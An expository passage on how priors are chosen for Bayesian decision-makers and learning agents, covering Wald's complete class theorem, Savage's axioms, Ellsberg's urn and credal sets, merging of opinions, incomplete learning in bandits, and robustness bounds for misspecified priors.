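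The argument also leaves the choice of prior open. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe two people, one of whom assigns an event a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.15. A third person can make a guaranteed profit by trading with both, but nobody can make a Dutch book against either one alone.

### Policies that nothing dominates

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, arrived at priors without using bets. His argument starts from dominance, where one policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

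The door example from the previous section, where an unopened door leads to a better room or to a trap, illustrates this. Suppose that looking through the window first lowers the reward by the equivalent of 0.1 per step. As before, $q$ is the prior probability of the bad world.

| Policy | Reward per step, good world | Reward per step, bad world | Bayes-optimal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter without looking | 1.0 | 0.0 | $q\le 0.2$ |
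| Look, then decide | 0.9 | 0.4 | $0.2\le q\le 0.8$ |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | $q\ge 0.8$ |
| Toss a coin between entering and staying | 0.75 | 0.25 | never |

Looking dominates the coin toss, and no prior makes the coin toss optimal. The other three policies are undominated, and each is optimal for some prior.

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes the geometry behind the general result. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its rewards in the good world and the bad world. Because the agent can randomize between policies, the points fill a convex region. An undominated policy lies on the upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The line has the equation $w_1x+w_2y=c$, and no point in the region gives a higher value of $w_1x+w_2y$. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are a prior for which the policy is Bayes-optimal.

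*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a version of Wald's complete class theorem in which, under certain compactness and continuity conditions, every undominated rule is either Bayes-optimal for some prior or a limit of such rules. The limits matter when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, the sample average is an undominated estimate of the mean of a normal distribution, but it is optimal only in the limit of ever wider priors.

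With finitely many environments, a Bayes-optimal policy is sure to be undominated if the prior gives every environment some weight, but it may be dominated if the prior gives any of them zero weight. If looking through the window did not reduce the reward, looking would earn 1 in the good world and 0.5 in the bad one, which dominates entering without looking. But an agent certain of the good world would rate the two policies equally, so it could choose the dominated one.

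*On Experiments* (2025) concludes that Bayesian methods provide "all the rules that a sensible decision maker should use". Under Wald's conditions they do, but it does not follow that a sensible agent must use a prior to choose among those rules. An agent could decide to look because looking has the smallest maximum regret, 0.1 in either world. Its choice would be consistent with any prior $q$ from 0.2 to 0.8, even though it had not used one.

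The implied prior can also change from one decision to the next. A maximin agent, which picks the option with the best worst case, stays in the room as if $q$ were at least 0.8. If it is offered a different door, which leads to the good room in the bad world and to the trap in the good world, it stays again, this time as if $q$ were at most 0.2. No single prior explains both choices, even though each is undominated by itself.

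Dominance may also rule out very little. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) examines a policy maker whose data, however plentiful, can only narrow a treatment's effect to a range. It proves that every decision rule in this setting is undominated, "regardless how eccentric it may appear". Similarly, for learning agents in very broad classes of environments, every policy is Pareto optimal.

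### Savage's axioms

A theory has to connect an agent's decisions to derive one prior that covers them all. The statistician Leonard Savage did this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory has states of the world, consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. For a learning agent, a state can be a full description of the environment, an act can be a policy, and a consequence can be the resulting history of rewards. The theory requires that the agent's choice not affect which state is true. This condition can fail if something in the environment predicts that choice.

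Savage's seven axioms concern the agent's preferences among acts:

- **P1:** The agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- **P2, the sure-thing principle:** If two acts have the same consequence in some states, what that consequence is does not affect the choice between them.
- **P3:** The agent ranks consequences the same way whatever it learns about the state.
- **P4:** The event on which the agent prefers to bet does not depend on the size of the prize.
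- **P5:** The agent prefers at least one consequence to another.
- **P6:** The states divide into pieces so small that changing an act's consequence on any one piece never reverses a strict preference.
- **P7:** If the agent likes every consequence of one act at least as much as the whole of another act, it likes the first act at least as much as the second. This extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences.

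Savage proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a unique probability distribution $P$ over states and a bounded utility function $U$ over consequences such that the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_P[U]$. The agent behaves as if it had $P$ and $U$ but, as Pawitan and Lee explain, need not be aware of either.

Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose an agent gives the bad world a probability of 0.2 but counts rewards there four times as heavily. It makes the same choices as an agent that gives both worlds equal probability and counts rewards equally. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits Drèze and Aumann with developing this objection. An observer who sees only an agent's choices therefore cannot separate what it believes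 from how much it cares about each environment.

P1 is also demanding. If an agent can only enter or stay, its choice shows only whether $q$ is above or below 0.5. To find the exact value, Savage needs the agent's preferences among acts that no policy could carry out, such as one that yields 1 in the bad world and 0 in the good one. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends this requirement by arguing that an ideally rational agent could compare any two hypothetical acts, and that adding acts need not change its original preferences. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* objects that an agent with only partial information cannot be expected to rank everything. The defence shows that an agent can complete its ranking, but there may be many ways to do so, each giving a different $q$.

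Savage himself limited the theory to what he called a small world, in which a person can work out in advance what to do after each possible discovery. He associated this kind of planning with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by his son, quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess this way. According to Binmore, Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

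Binmore explains that the axioms require only consistency, so a roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy all of them with the wrong probabilities. Savage valued consistency because checking for it lets people find and revise careless judgments, but they can do this only in a world small enough to check. Physicists keep using quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each is accurate in its own domain. Similarly, a designer can write down a hypothesis class and treat it as a small world, but Savage's theorem does not guarantee that the class contains the true environment.

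### Ellsberg's urn

Even in a very small world, people may not want to follow the axioms. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The bets have these payoffs in dollars:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
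| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most people prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. If they were maximizing expected payoff, the first choice would imply $P(\text{red})>P(\text{black})$. The second would imply

$$P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow})$$

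and therefore $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$. No probabilities satisfy both.

The preferences violate axiom P2. The second pair of bets is the first pair with the payoff on yellow raised from 0 to 100 in both bets. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so under P2 this change should not reverse the preference.

Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, but later experiments found the same pattern. He was impressed that many people kept to their choices after he explained the conflict. Savage had once revised his answers when the economist Maurice Allais caught him breaking P2 in a different puzzle, but with Ellsberg's bets he wanted to keep the choices that broke it. Many people still preferred red to yellow after one red ball was removed, which left 29 red balls against an average of 30 yellow ones if the two unknown colours are equally likely.

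Ellsberg connected these choices with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty that has no numerical probability, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. But Knight did not foresee the experiment's result. He had described a similar urn and thought that someone who didn't know its contents would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

### Sets of priors

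An agent can represent what it knows about the urn by keeping every distribution that fits. Writing the probabilities in the order red, black, yellow, these are

$$C=\{(\tfrac13,\;x,\;\tfrac23-x):0\le x\le\tfrac23\}$$

This is a credal set, which Kosoy and Pathak define in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. They credit the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and a general theory of such sets to the statistician Peter Walley.

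The lower expectation of an act $f$ is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C[f]=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[U(f)]$$

A maximin agent picks the act with the highest lower expectation. If utility equals dollars, the lower expectations are 33.3 for "red" and 0 for "black"; they are 66.7 for "black or yellow" and 33.3 for "red or yellow". The agent therefore picks "red" and "black or yellow", which are the common choices.

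Wald had recommended a worst-case rule for problems in which no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gave the rule an axiomatic foundation like Savage's. In its framework, a consequence can be a lottery with known odds, so an agent can mix two acts by tossing a coin. The standard independence axiom, the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle, requires that if an agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it also prefers a mixture of $f$ with any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is constant, that is, when it gives the same lottery in every state.

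The restriction allows for hedging. Bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, so a maximin agent is indifferent between them. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it wins with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ whatever the urn contains, and its lower expectation rises to 33.3. Under full independence, a mixture of two equally good bets could not be better than either. Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which such a mixture is never worse than the bets it combines.

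An agent ranks acts by lower expectation, for some utility function and some credal set, exactly when its preferences satisfy these axioms, are complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, and strictly favor at least one act over another. The credal set is unique. If it contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

This theorem has the same limits as Savage's. It requires the agent to rank every pair of acts, and it does not determine which credal set to use. The set need not contain every distribution that fits the evidence. Ellsberg thought that an agent using pure maximin over all reasonable distributions would ignore useful judgments, so he proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its expected payoff under a best estimate and its lowest expected payoff over those distributions. If the best estimate is one third for each colour and gets a weight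 of 1/4, "black" scores 8.3 and "red or yellow" scores 41.7. The scores of the other two bets do not change, so the agent still makes the common choices. This rule is equivalent to maximin over a smaller credal set, in which the probability of black lies between 1/12 and 7/12.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that maximin counts bad possibilities twice, since a best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg anticipated this objection and answered that a best estimate might rest on so little evidence that it changes with a person's mood, and that a cautious person can reasonably want a choice that does not depend on that estimate.

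Pawitan and Lee argue that ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, can lose an agent money. Suppose a ball will be drawn from an urn of black, red and yellow balls, and an agent sells two bets that each pay 100 dollars if they win. It charges 30 dollars for "black" and 65 for "red or yellow", slightly less than it would if it knew that the urn held equal numbers of each colour. Somebody can buy both bets for 95 dollars and collect 100 whichever ball is drawn.

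The argument works only if the agent buys and sells each bet at the same price. An agent with a credal set can use the lower expectation as its highest buying price and the upper expectation, the maximum over the set, as its lowest selling price. It would then demand 66.7 dollars for "black" and 100 for "red or yellow". Under any distribution in the set, every trade the agent accepts has an expected gain of at least zero, so no collection of these trades can lose money in every state, and a Dutch book is impossible.

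However, an agent that avoids sure losses can still refuse a sure gain. If this agent is offered "black" for 30 dollars and, separately, "red or yellow" for 35, it refuses both, because their lower expectations are 0 and 33.3. Together the bets cost 65 and always pay 100. The agent would accept the pair if it considered both offers at once, so it has to apply maximin to whole policies rather than single bets. Even then it can be dynamically inconsistent, later preferring to abandon the policy it chose at the start.

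The other Bayesian reply is that the agent does not need a credal set, because it can put a second-order prior over the distributions in that set. Suppose the agent considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely. The average is 30, so the probability of drawing black is 1/3, and the agent is indifferent within each pair of Ellsberg's bets. For a single bet, any second-order prior reduces to a single distribution in this way.

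The extra detail in a second-order prior matters when the agent can learn. Suppose the agent sees one ball drawn and returned before it chooses between "red" and "black". If the ball is black, the probability of black on the next draw rises from 33.3% to 44.8%. Seeing the ball is therefore worth up to 3.83 dollars. An agent that knew there were exactly 30 black balls would pay nothing to see it. The second-order prior therefore does represent ignorance, by determining how far the agent's beliefs will move and how much it will pay for information.

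But the agent has to decide which second-order prior to use. It could instead suppose that a fair coin toss decided the colour of each of the 60 balls. This would not change the first bet, but seeing a black ball would raise the probability of black only to 33.9%, and the look would be worth 19 cents. A Bayesian unsure which prior to use can average them with a third-order prior, which again gives a definite answer to every choice. Savage was wary of such constructions because they led to an "endless hierarchy", although statisticians now use hierarchical models routinely. The agent still has to choose the weights at the top level, and it can satisfy all of Savage's axioms with any of them.

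## When the prior includes the truth but weights it badly

An agent can satisfy every axiom in the previous section and still give its true environment far too little weight. As long as that weight is positive, Bayes' rule can correct the mistake, because each observation moves weight toward the environments that predicted it best. But the agent's observations depend on its actions, and some wrong beliefs lead it to avoid the actions that would correct them.

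### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main positive result in 1962, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. Let $P$ be the true distribution over endless sequences of observations and $Q$ the distribution somebody believes in. If every event with positive probability under $P$ also has positive probability under $Q$, then with $P$-probability 1

$$\sup_E\,\big|P(E|h_t)-Q(E|h_t)\big|\to 0$$

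where $h_t$ is the first $t$ observations and $E$ ranges over all events, including events about the infinite future.

We can apply the theorem to a learning agent by fixing its policy $\pi$. The policy and the true environment $\mu$ together produce a distribution over histories. The agent's belief is a weighted average of the distributions that $\pi$ produces with each environment in its hypothesis class. This average includes the true distribution with weight $w(\mu)$, so the theorem's condition holds whenever $w(\mu)>0$.

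Low weight also costs surprisingly little in prediction. Let $D_t$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the next observation and the agent's prediction of it, which is zero only if the two are the same. The expected sum of these divergences equals the expected logarithm of $\mu(h)/\sum_\nu w(\nu)\nu(h)$, and this ratio can never exceed $1/w(\mu)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big]\le\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

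An agent that gives the truth a weight of one in a million has an expected total error of at most 13.8 nats, however long it runs.

A continuous prior over $p$, such as the uniform prior, gives probability zero to an arm's long-run success rate being exactly 0.7. If $p=0.7$, that event is certain, so the theorem does not apply. However, an agent that keeps pulling the arm learns to predict the next pull.

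Both distributions in the theorem describe the histories that $\pi$ produces, so the agent learns to predict what will happen if it keeps following $\pi$. The theorem does not cover what would happen if the agent did something else.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which a seller never learns the best price. The seller offers a price $x$ to one customer after another and knows that the chance of a sale is either $1.4-0.9x$ or $0.8-0.3x$. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer, will charge 1. At that price both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller's belief stays at 2/3 forever, whatever customers do. The seller predicts the chance of a sale correctly but never discovers that the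 best price would bring in 9% more expected revenue if the first formula is true, or 7% more if the second is.

This seller's prior is reasonable, since it gives each possibility at least a third of the weight. Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's beliefs converge under every pricing policy, but the seller can remain undecided in the limit, and often does under this short-sighted rule. If the seller keeps every price a fixed distance from the uninformative one, its belief approaches the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues also construct two modified versions of the rule whose expected total loss stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

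### Optimal agents that stop learning

In the two-pull problem from the first section, the agent chose between an arm that always pays 0.55 and an arm that pays 1 with unknown probability $p$. With a uniform prior, the agent tried the unknown arm first. With a Beta(1,3) prior, which has a count of one for "pays" and three for "does not pay", the agent expects the unknown arm to pay 0.25. A success would raise this only to 0.40, so the agent would take the known arm second whatever the first result. Trying the unknown arm first therefore has an expected total of $0.25+0.55=0.80$, against 1.10 for taking the known arm twice.

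The agent therefore never tries the unknown arm, and its posterior equals its prior. If $p$ is really 0.9, its expected reward is 1.10, compared with 1.765 for the agent with the uniform prior and 1.80 for the best policy. Every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is in the agent's hypothesis class, and the agent has calculated correctly.

Overrating the arm would do less lasting harm than underrating it, because the agent would pull the arm and enough failures would correct its estimate. An agent that underrates an arm may never pull it often enough to see the successes that would show its value.

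A pessimistic agent has more reason to experiment when more pulls lie ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, the Gittins index for one success and three failures is 0.567, just above 0.55, so the agent tries the unknown arm once. If that pull fails, the index drops to 0.470 and the agent switches permanently to the known arm, because pulling it gives no information about the unknown one. Both this agent and the one with the uniform prior follow the optimal policy for their priors, but if $p=0.6$, so that the unknown arm is better, the pessimistic agent abandons it after the first pull 40% of the time. The agent with the uniform prior abandons it after three initial failures, which happens 6.4% of the time.

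Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the optimal Bayesian policy with discounted rewards can, with positive probability, settle on a suboptimal price forever. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit Rothschild with calling this "incomplete learning". According to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller can choose any price in a range, because an optimal seller's prices can converge to an uninformative one.

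Discounting is essential to these results. A test reduces reward now, and the discounted benefit of finding a better arm is limited, so at some point the agent expects another test to lose more than it gains. However, the agent may gain very little by never testing again. If it retried the abandoned arm on every thousandth pull, it would lose at most about 0.00002 units of discounted reward, out of a total of 55, and would eventually learn $p$. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove more generally that for any positive tolerance, some policy within that tolerance of the optimal expected reward lets the agent learn every parameter that the data can identify, although other policies just as close to the optimum behave very differently in the long run.

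The problem is more severe when each decision-maker acts only once. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) gives an example in which people choose in turn between two actions with fixed but unknown rewards, and each person sees all earlier results. The first person takes the action with the higher expected reward under the prior. If its actual reward is higher than the other action's expected reward, everyone later takes it too, and nobody ever tries the other action.

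Thompson sampling avoids permanent lock-in on this problem because its random draws occasionally favour the arm that looks worse. With the Beta(1,3) prior, the chance that a draw of $p$ exceeds 0.55 is 9.1% per pull, so the agent waits 11 pulls on average before first trying that arm. With a more pessimistic Beta(1,30) prior, the average wait is about 25 billion pulls.

### Small errors and short runs

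The Beta(1,3) agent's loss is much smaller when averaged over environments. It earns 0.665 less than the agent with the uniform prior when $p=0.9$, but 0.55 more when $p=0$, because it does not waste a pull. If $p$ really is drawn from the uniform distribution, these differences almost cancel, and the Beta(1,3) agent earns only 0.008 less on average.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound this kind of average loss for Thompson sampling. Their motivating example is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. A guarantee that the site will eventually learn the visitor's tastes is of little use there. They suppose that nature draws the environment from a true prior $P$ while the agent uses a different prior $P'$. The total variation distance $\varepsilon$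 between the priors is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the average payments of the best and worst arms never differ by more than $B$, then over $H$ rounds

$$\big|R_P(P)-R_P(P')\big|\le 2H^2\varepsilon B$$

where $R_P(P')$ is the expected total reward of Thompson sampling with prior $P'$, averaged over environments from $P$.

The proof compares a run of Thompson sampling under each prior. Averaged over histories, the two posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at any step, and so do the action probabilities. The chance that the two runs have diverged by the end is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$, and if they diverge, the agent can lose at most $BH$. The bound does not depend on the number of arms or the form of the priors.

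With ten recommendations and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the site loses at most 2 clicks out of 10. With 50 recommendations, the bound is 50 clicks, which is the most the site could lose anyway. The bound is also uninformative in the two-pull problem, where the distance between the uniform and Beta(1,3) priors is 0.385 and the bound of 3.1 exceeds any possible loss. The wrong prior helps Thompson sampling in that problem. It earns 1.092 with the Beta(1,3) prior and 1.074 with the correct one, because the pessimistic prior reduces its tendency to explore too much in short runs.

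The factor of $H^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. When there are far more arms than rounds, Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which Thompson sampling loses about $H^2\varepsilon/2$. For an agent that computes the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, the loss grows at most linearly in $H$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one prior with the other then changes any policy's average total reward by at most $H\varepsilon$, so the policy that is best under the wrong prior falls short of the best policy under the true prior by at most $2H\varepsilon$.

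These bounds give an agent little protection in any single environment. Applying them to one environment $\mu$ means treating the true prior as putting all its weight on $\mu$, so the distance $\varepsilon$ is $1-w(\mu)$. The bound for Thompson sampling then exceeds the largest possible loss unless the agent was already almost sure that $\mu$ was the true environment. The bound for the Bayes-optimal agent exceeds it whenever that agent gave $\mu$ a prior probability below one half.

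### The cost of changing a confident agent's mind

Shufaro and colleagues, whose chemotherapy simulation appeared earlier, derive a lower bound on loss in a fixed environment. An agent chooses among $K$ doses and puts a prior probability of $1-\epsilon$ on the wrong one, dividing the rest equally. The logarithm of the odds that the wrong dose is best, relative to the dose that really is, starts at $L_0=\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)(K-1)}{\epsilon}$. The two doses' success rates differ by $\Delta$. For some such bandit, the expected regret before the agent can name the best dose with an error probability of at most $\delta$ is at least

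$$\frac{(1-\delta)L_0+2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}-1}{4\ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}}$$

The result covers agents that are never less likely to choose a dose than one they consider less promising. Thompson sampling meets this condition.

In their example, an agent choosing among eight doses is 80% confident in a wrong one, with $\Delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.01$. The odds start at 28 to 1 in favor of that dose over the right one. In the bandit they construct, the wrong dose succeeds 40% of the time and the right one 60%, so each trial of either dose shifts the log-odds toward the truth by only 0.081 on average. The formula gives a regret of 6.02, equal to about 30 uses of a dose that is 0.2 worse than the best.

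Much of this loss does not come from the prior. The proof averages two lower bounds on how many times the agent uses the wrong dose: 14 to overcome the initial odds and, whatever the prior, 46 to reach 99% certainty. The agent's misplaced confidence alone therefore accounts for at least 14 uses. That minimum rises slowly with confidence, to 34 if the agent is 99% sure of the wrong dose and 48 if it is 99.9% sure.

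The growth is only logarithmic because the agent keeps testing its mistaken belief. It expects the dose to work 60% of the time, uses it and sees it work 40% of the time. The Beta(1,3) agent is much less confident, but it never corrects its error because it never pulls the arm it is wrong about.

### Guarantees for every environment

An agent can protect itself by exploring more than its prior recommends. The algorithm in *EUBRL*, by Jianfei Ma and Wee Sun Lee, plans in the mean MDP but changes the rewards. For each state and action it computes an uncertainty $\mathcal{E}$, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a weight $P_U=\mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max}$. It then plans with the reward

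$$(1-P_U)\,\hat r+P_U\,\mathcal{E}$$

where $\hat r$ is the expected reward under the posterior. Unfamiliar actions thus earn credit for being unfamiliar, and familiar ones for what they pay. On the Chain problem, this agent collected 3,473 on average over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for the mean MDP without a bonus.

The main theorem holds with high probability in every MDP with finitely many states and actions, so it does not average over a prior. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, regret is at most of order

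$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}+(1+\Lambda_T)\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\Lambda_R\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The constants $\Lambda_T$ and $\Lambda_R$ measure how much the prior can distort the agent's estimates of transitions and rewards. They do not appear in the term that grows with $\sqrt T$, so a bad prior adds a roughly fixed cost. That cost can still be large. For a Dirichlet prior with $\alpha$ imaginary counts per next state, $\Lambda_T$ is $\alpha$, and a prior with a thousand such counts multiplies the middle term by about a thousand. In long runs the bound nevertheless matches the best achievable worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors, which the paper calls "nearly minimax-optimal".

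This guarantee requires the prior's influence to fade in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ visits, and the measured uncertainty to fall no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Dirichlet priors on transitions combined with normal priors on rewards satisfy both conditions. The Normal-Gamma prior, which also estimates how noisy rewards are, can violate the uncertainty condition when rewards are deterministic, because the agent becomes certain too quickly. The theorem also measures regret from the states the agent reaches, so an agent in a trap can have zero regret.

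The designer must also scale the uncertainty by a large enough factor $\eta$. *EUBRL* includes a counterexample with $\eta=1$ and two arms with identical, highly concentrated priors. Suppose each prior has a hundred imaginary successes and a hundred imaginary failures. Before any pull, both arms have $P_U=1$ and score 0.0012, the variance of the belief about each arm's expected reward. The agent picks one at random. After a single pull, $P_U$ for that arm falls to 0.995, and its expected reward of about 0.5 enters the score with a weight of 0.005. The arm now scores 0.0037, three times the untried arm's score. If the agent picked the worse arm, it is likely to stay with that arm forever, provided the arm succeeds often enough to keep its score above the other's.

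The concentrated prior is only part of the cause. With uniform priors and $\eta=1$, the first arm the agent pulls also scores higher than the untried arm after one pull, even if that pull fails. With the concentrated priors, $\eta$ would have to exceed about 200 for the agent to try the other arm next.

Rothschild's result and this theorem are consistent because the algorithm is not Bayes-optimal. Its bonus makes it run tests that a Bayes-optimal agent would skip. These tests sacrifice some expected reward under the prior but protect the agent in environments to which the prior gives too little weight. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is also consistent with the burn-in cost. If only one patient in a thousand has a condition that makes the agent's preferred dose wrong, that patient can suffer the full burn-in cost while the average over patients barely changes.

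### Priors learned from earlier tasks

A designer with data from many related tasks can estimate the prior instead of guessing it. In the scheme of Simchowitz and colleagues, the agent explores in earlier tasks, estimates the distribution they came from and uses it as the prior for Thompson sampling in the next task. By the sensitivity bound, an estimate within a total variation distance of 0.005 is enough to ensure that the site loses no more than one click over ten recommendations. Exploration in the earlier tasks matters because the logs contain no evidence about options the agent never tried.

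Meta-reinforcement learning often skips the explicit estimate. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains, the designer specifies a distribution $p$ over tasks and trains one agent on many tasks from it, so that the agent can adapt quickly to a new one. In memory-based methods such as RL², a recurrent network carries information forward, so its actions can depend on the whole history within a task. Training adjusts the network to increase its average reward over tasks drawn from $p$.

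A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the same kind of average, with the prior $w$ in place of $p$. Real training only approximates the best history-dependent policy, but if it found that policy, the network would act exactly like a Bayesian agent with prior $p$, without storing a prior or applying Bayes' rule.

Choosing the training tasks therefore amounts to choosing the prior, even if the designer does not think of it that way. Suppose an agent is trained on two-pull problems in which $p$ comes from Beta(1,3). Ideal training would teach it never to pull the unknown arm. If the tasks after training come from Beta(3,1) instead, the agent still earns 1.10, although the best policy for the new tasks would earn 1.50 on average, and more training on the old tasks would not help. The training objective does not constrain the network's behaviour in tasks that never occurred during training, so in those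 tasks the agent need not act like a Bayesian with any sensible prior.

Shufaro and colleagues prove that a change of distribution can remove much of a learned prior's value. In their construction, the new distribution leaves a model's recommendations unchanged for half the possible best policies and makes them random for the other half. If the model originally recommended each policy equally often, this halves the information its recommendations carry about the best policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is also only half the original information.

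They point out that nobody can detect such a shift from the old distribution's data alone, and they use the result to argue for priors based on physical models over priors from language models. The theorem itself doesn't support one over the other, because it shows only that a damaging shift exists and it applies to any recommender with the right symmetry. They acknowledge that a dosing model would be just as wrong if it ignored a patient's deficiency in the enzyme that clears the drug. But they claim physical models have an advantage because somebody can measure their parameters again in a new group of patients.

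### Priors over network weights

Choosing a prior is harder still when the hypotheses are neural networks. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights, and the prior is usually a normal distribution. Designers rarely have beliefs about individual weights, so they choose this prior mainly for convenience.

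In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested the quality of the resulting posteriors by raising their density to the power $1/T$. Setting $T<1$ concentrates the posterior and makes the agent more certain than it would be under Bayes' rule. If the prior and the model of the data are both correct, $T=1$ should perform best on average. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance instead improved as they lowered $T$, even on the game for which they had tuned the algorithm at $T=1$. Researchers had already seen this "cold posterior effect" in image classification, but it is more surprising in reinforcement learning, where an overconfident agent should explore too little. Yet on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, an ensemble of networks, each a single best fit, also did better than samples from the full posterior.

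To find out whether the prior was responsible, they trained ordinary Q-networks on 18 environments and examined the weights. Extreme values were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. Agents with a Laplace prior performed better than those with a normal one. Agents performed better still with a prior fitted separately to each layer's weights in networks trained on other tasks.

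This supports the view that the usual prior is poor, but it does not show that the prior alone causes the effect. The weights of a trained network also reflect how the training algorithm works, so they are not a direct sample from a correct prior. Van der Vaart and colleagues also found that the prediction errors in Q-learning did not follow the normal distribution that the agents assumed. This error is in the hypotheses themselves, so reweighting them does not remove it.

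### Learning from a fixed dataset first

Offline reinforcement learning can deliberately build untested pessimism into an agent. The agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without acting, and most methods penalize or forbid actions that rarely occur in the data because the agent has no reliable estimate of their results. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that this pessimism makes sense if nobody will update the policy after deployment. But if the agent will keep learning, an action it gives almost no probability is hard to recover, even if the action is good.

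They propose training an "adaptive policy prior", which is a starting policy rather than a distribution over environments, though it can be derived from one. A limited dataset leaves a posterior over MDPs that agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. The best policy for that posterior depends on the agent's history, so it can try a promising unfamiliar action and abandon it if it fails. The conservative policy does not do this, because it treats a lack of evidence about an action as evidence against it.

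The proposal is a position paper, and its case for lasting harm rests partly on other researchers' findings that fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning mostly changes how often they use behaviours they already had. The proposal also assumes that the agent can recover from a failed experiment. Ni and colleagues reply that an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse. However, an action may be missing from the data because the people who collected the data knew the action was dangerous. A posterior can account for this only if the prior links an action's absence from the data to its danger.

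## The search for a prior that suits every environment

If no axiom selects the prior and a bad one can do lasting damage, a designer might look for a prior that favours no particular environment and therefore works in all of them. The obvious candidate gives every possibility the same weight. A more sophisticated one, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate.

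### Treating all possibilities as equally likely

Philosophers call the rule of giving all possibilities equal probability the principle of indifference. The difficulty is that the result depends on how the designer describes the possibilities. In the two-pull problem, the agent had a uniform prior over $p$, the unknown arm's chance of paying. Another designer, just as ignorant, might describe the unknown arm by $q=(1-p)^2$, the chance that two pulls in a row both fail, and make $q$ uniform between 0 and 1. Each value of $p$ corresponds to exactly one value of $q$, so both descriptions cover the same arms. But a uniform density for $q$ gives $p$ the density

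$$f(p)=\left|\frac{dq}{dp}\right|=2(1-p)$$

This is the Beta(1,2) distribution, under which the agent expects a reward of 1/3 from the unknown arm. A success would raise the estimate only to 1/2, still below the known arm's 0.55, so this agent never tries the unknown arm, unlike the agent with a uniform prior over $p$.

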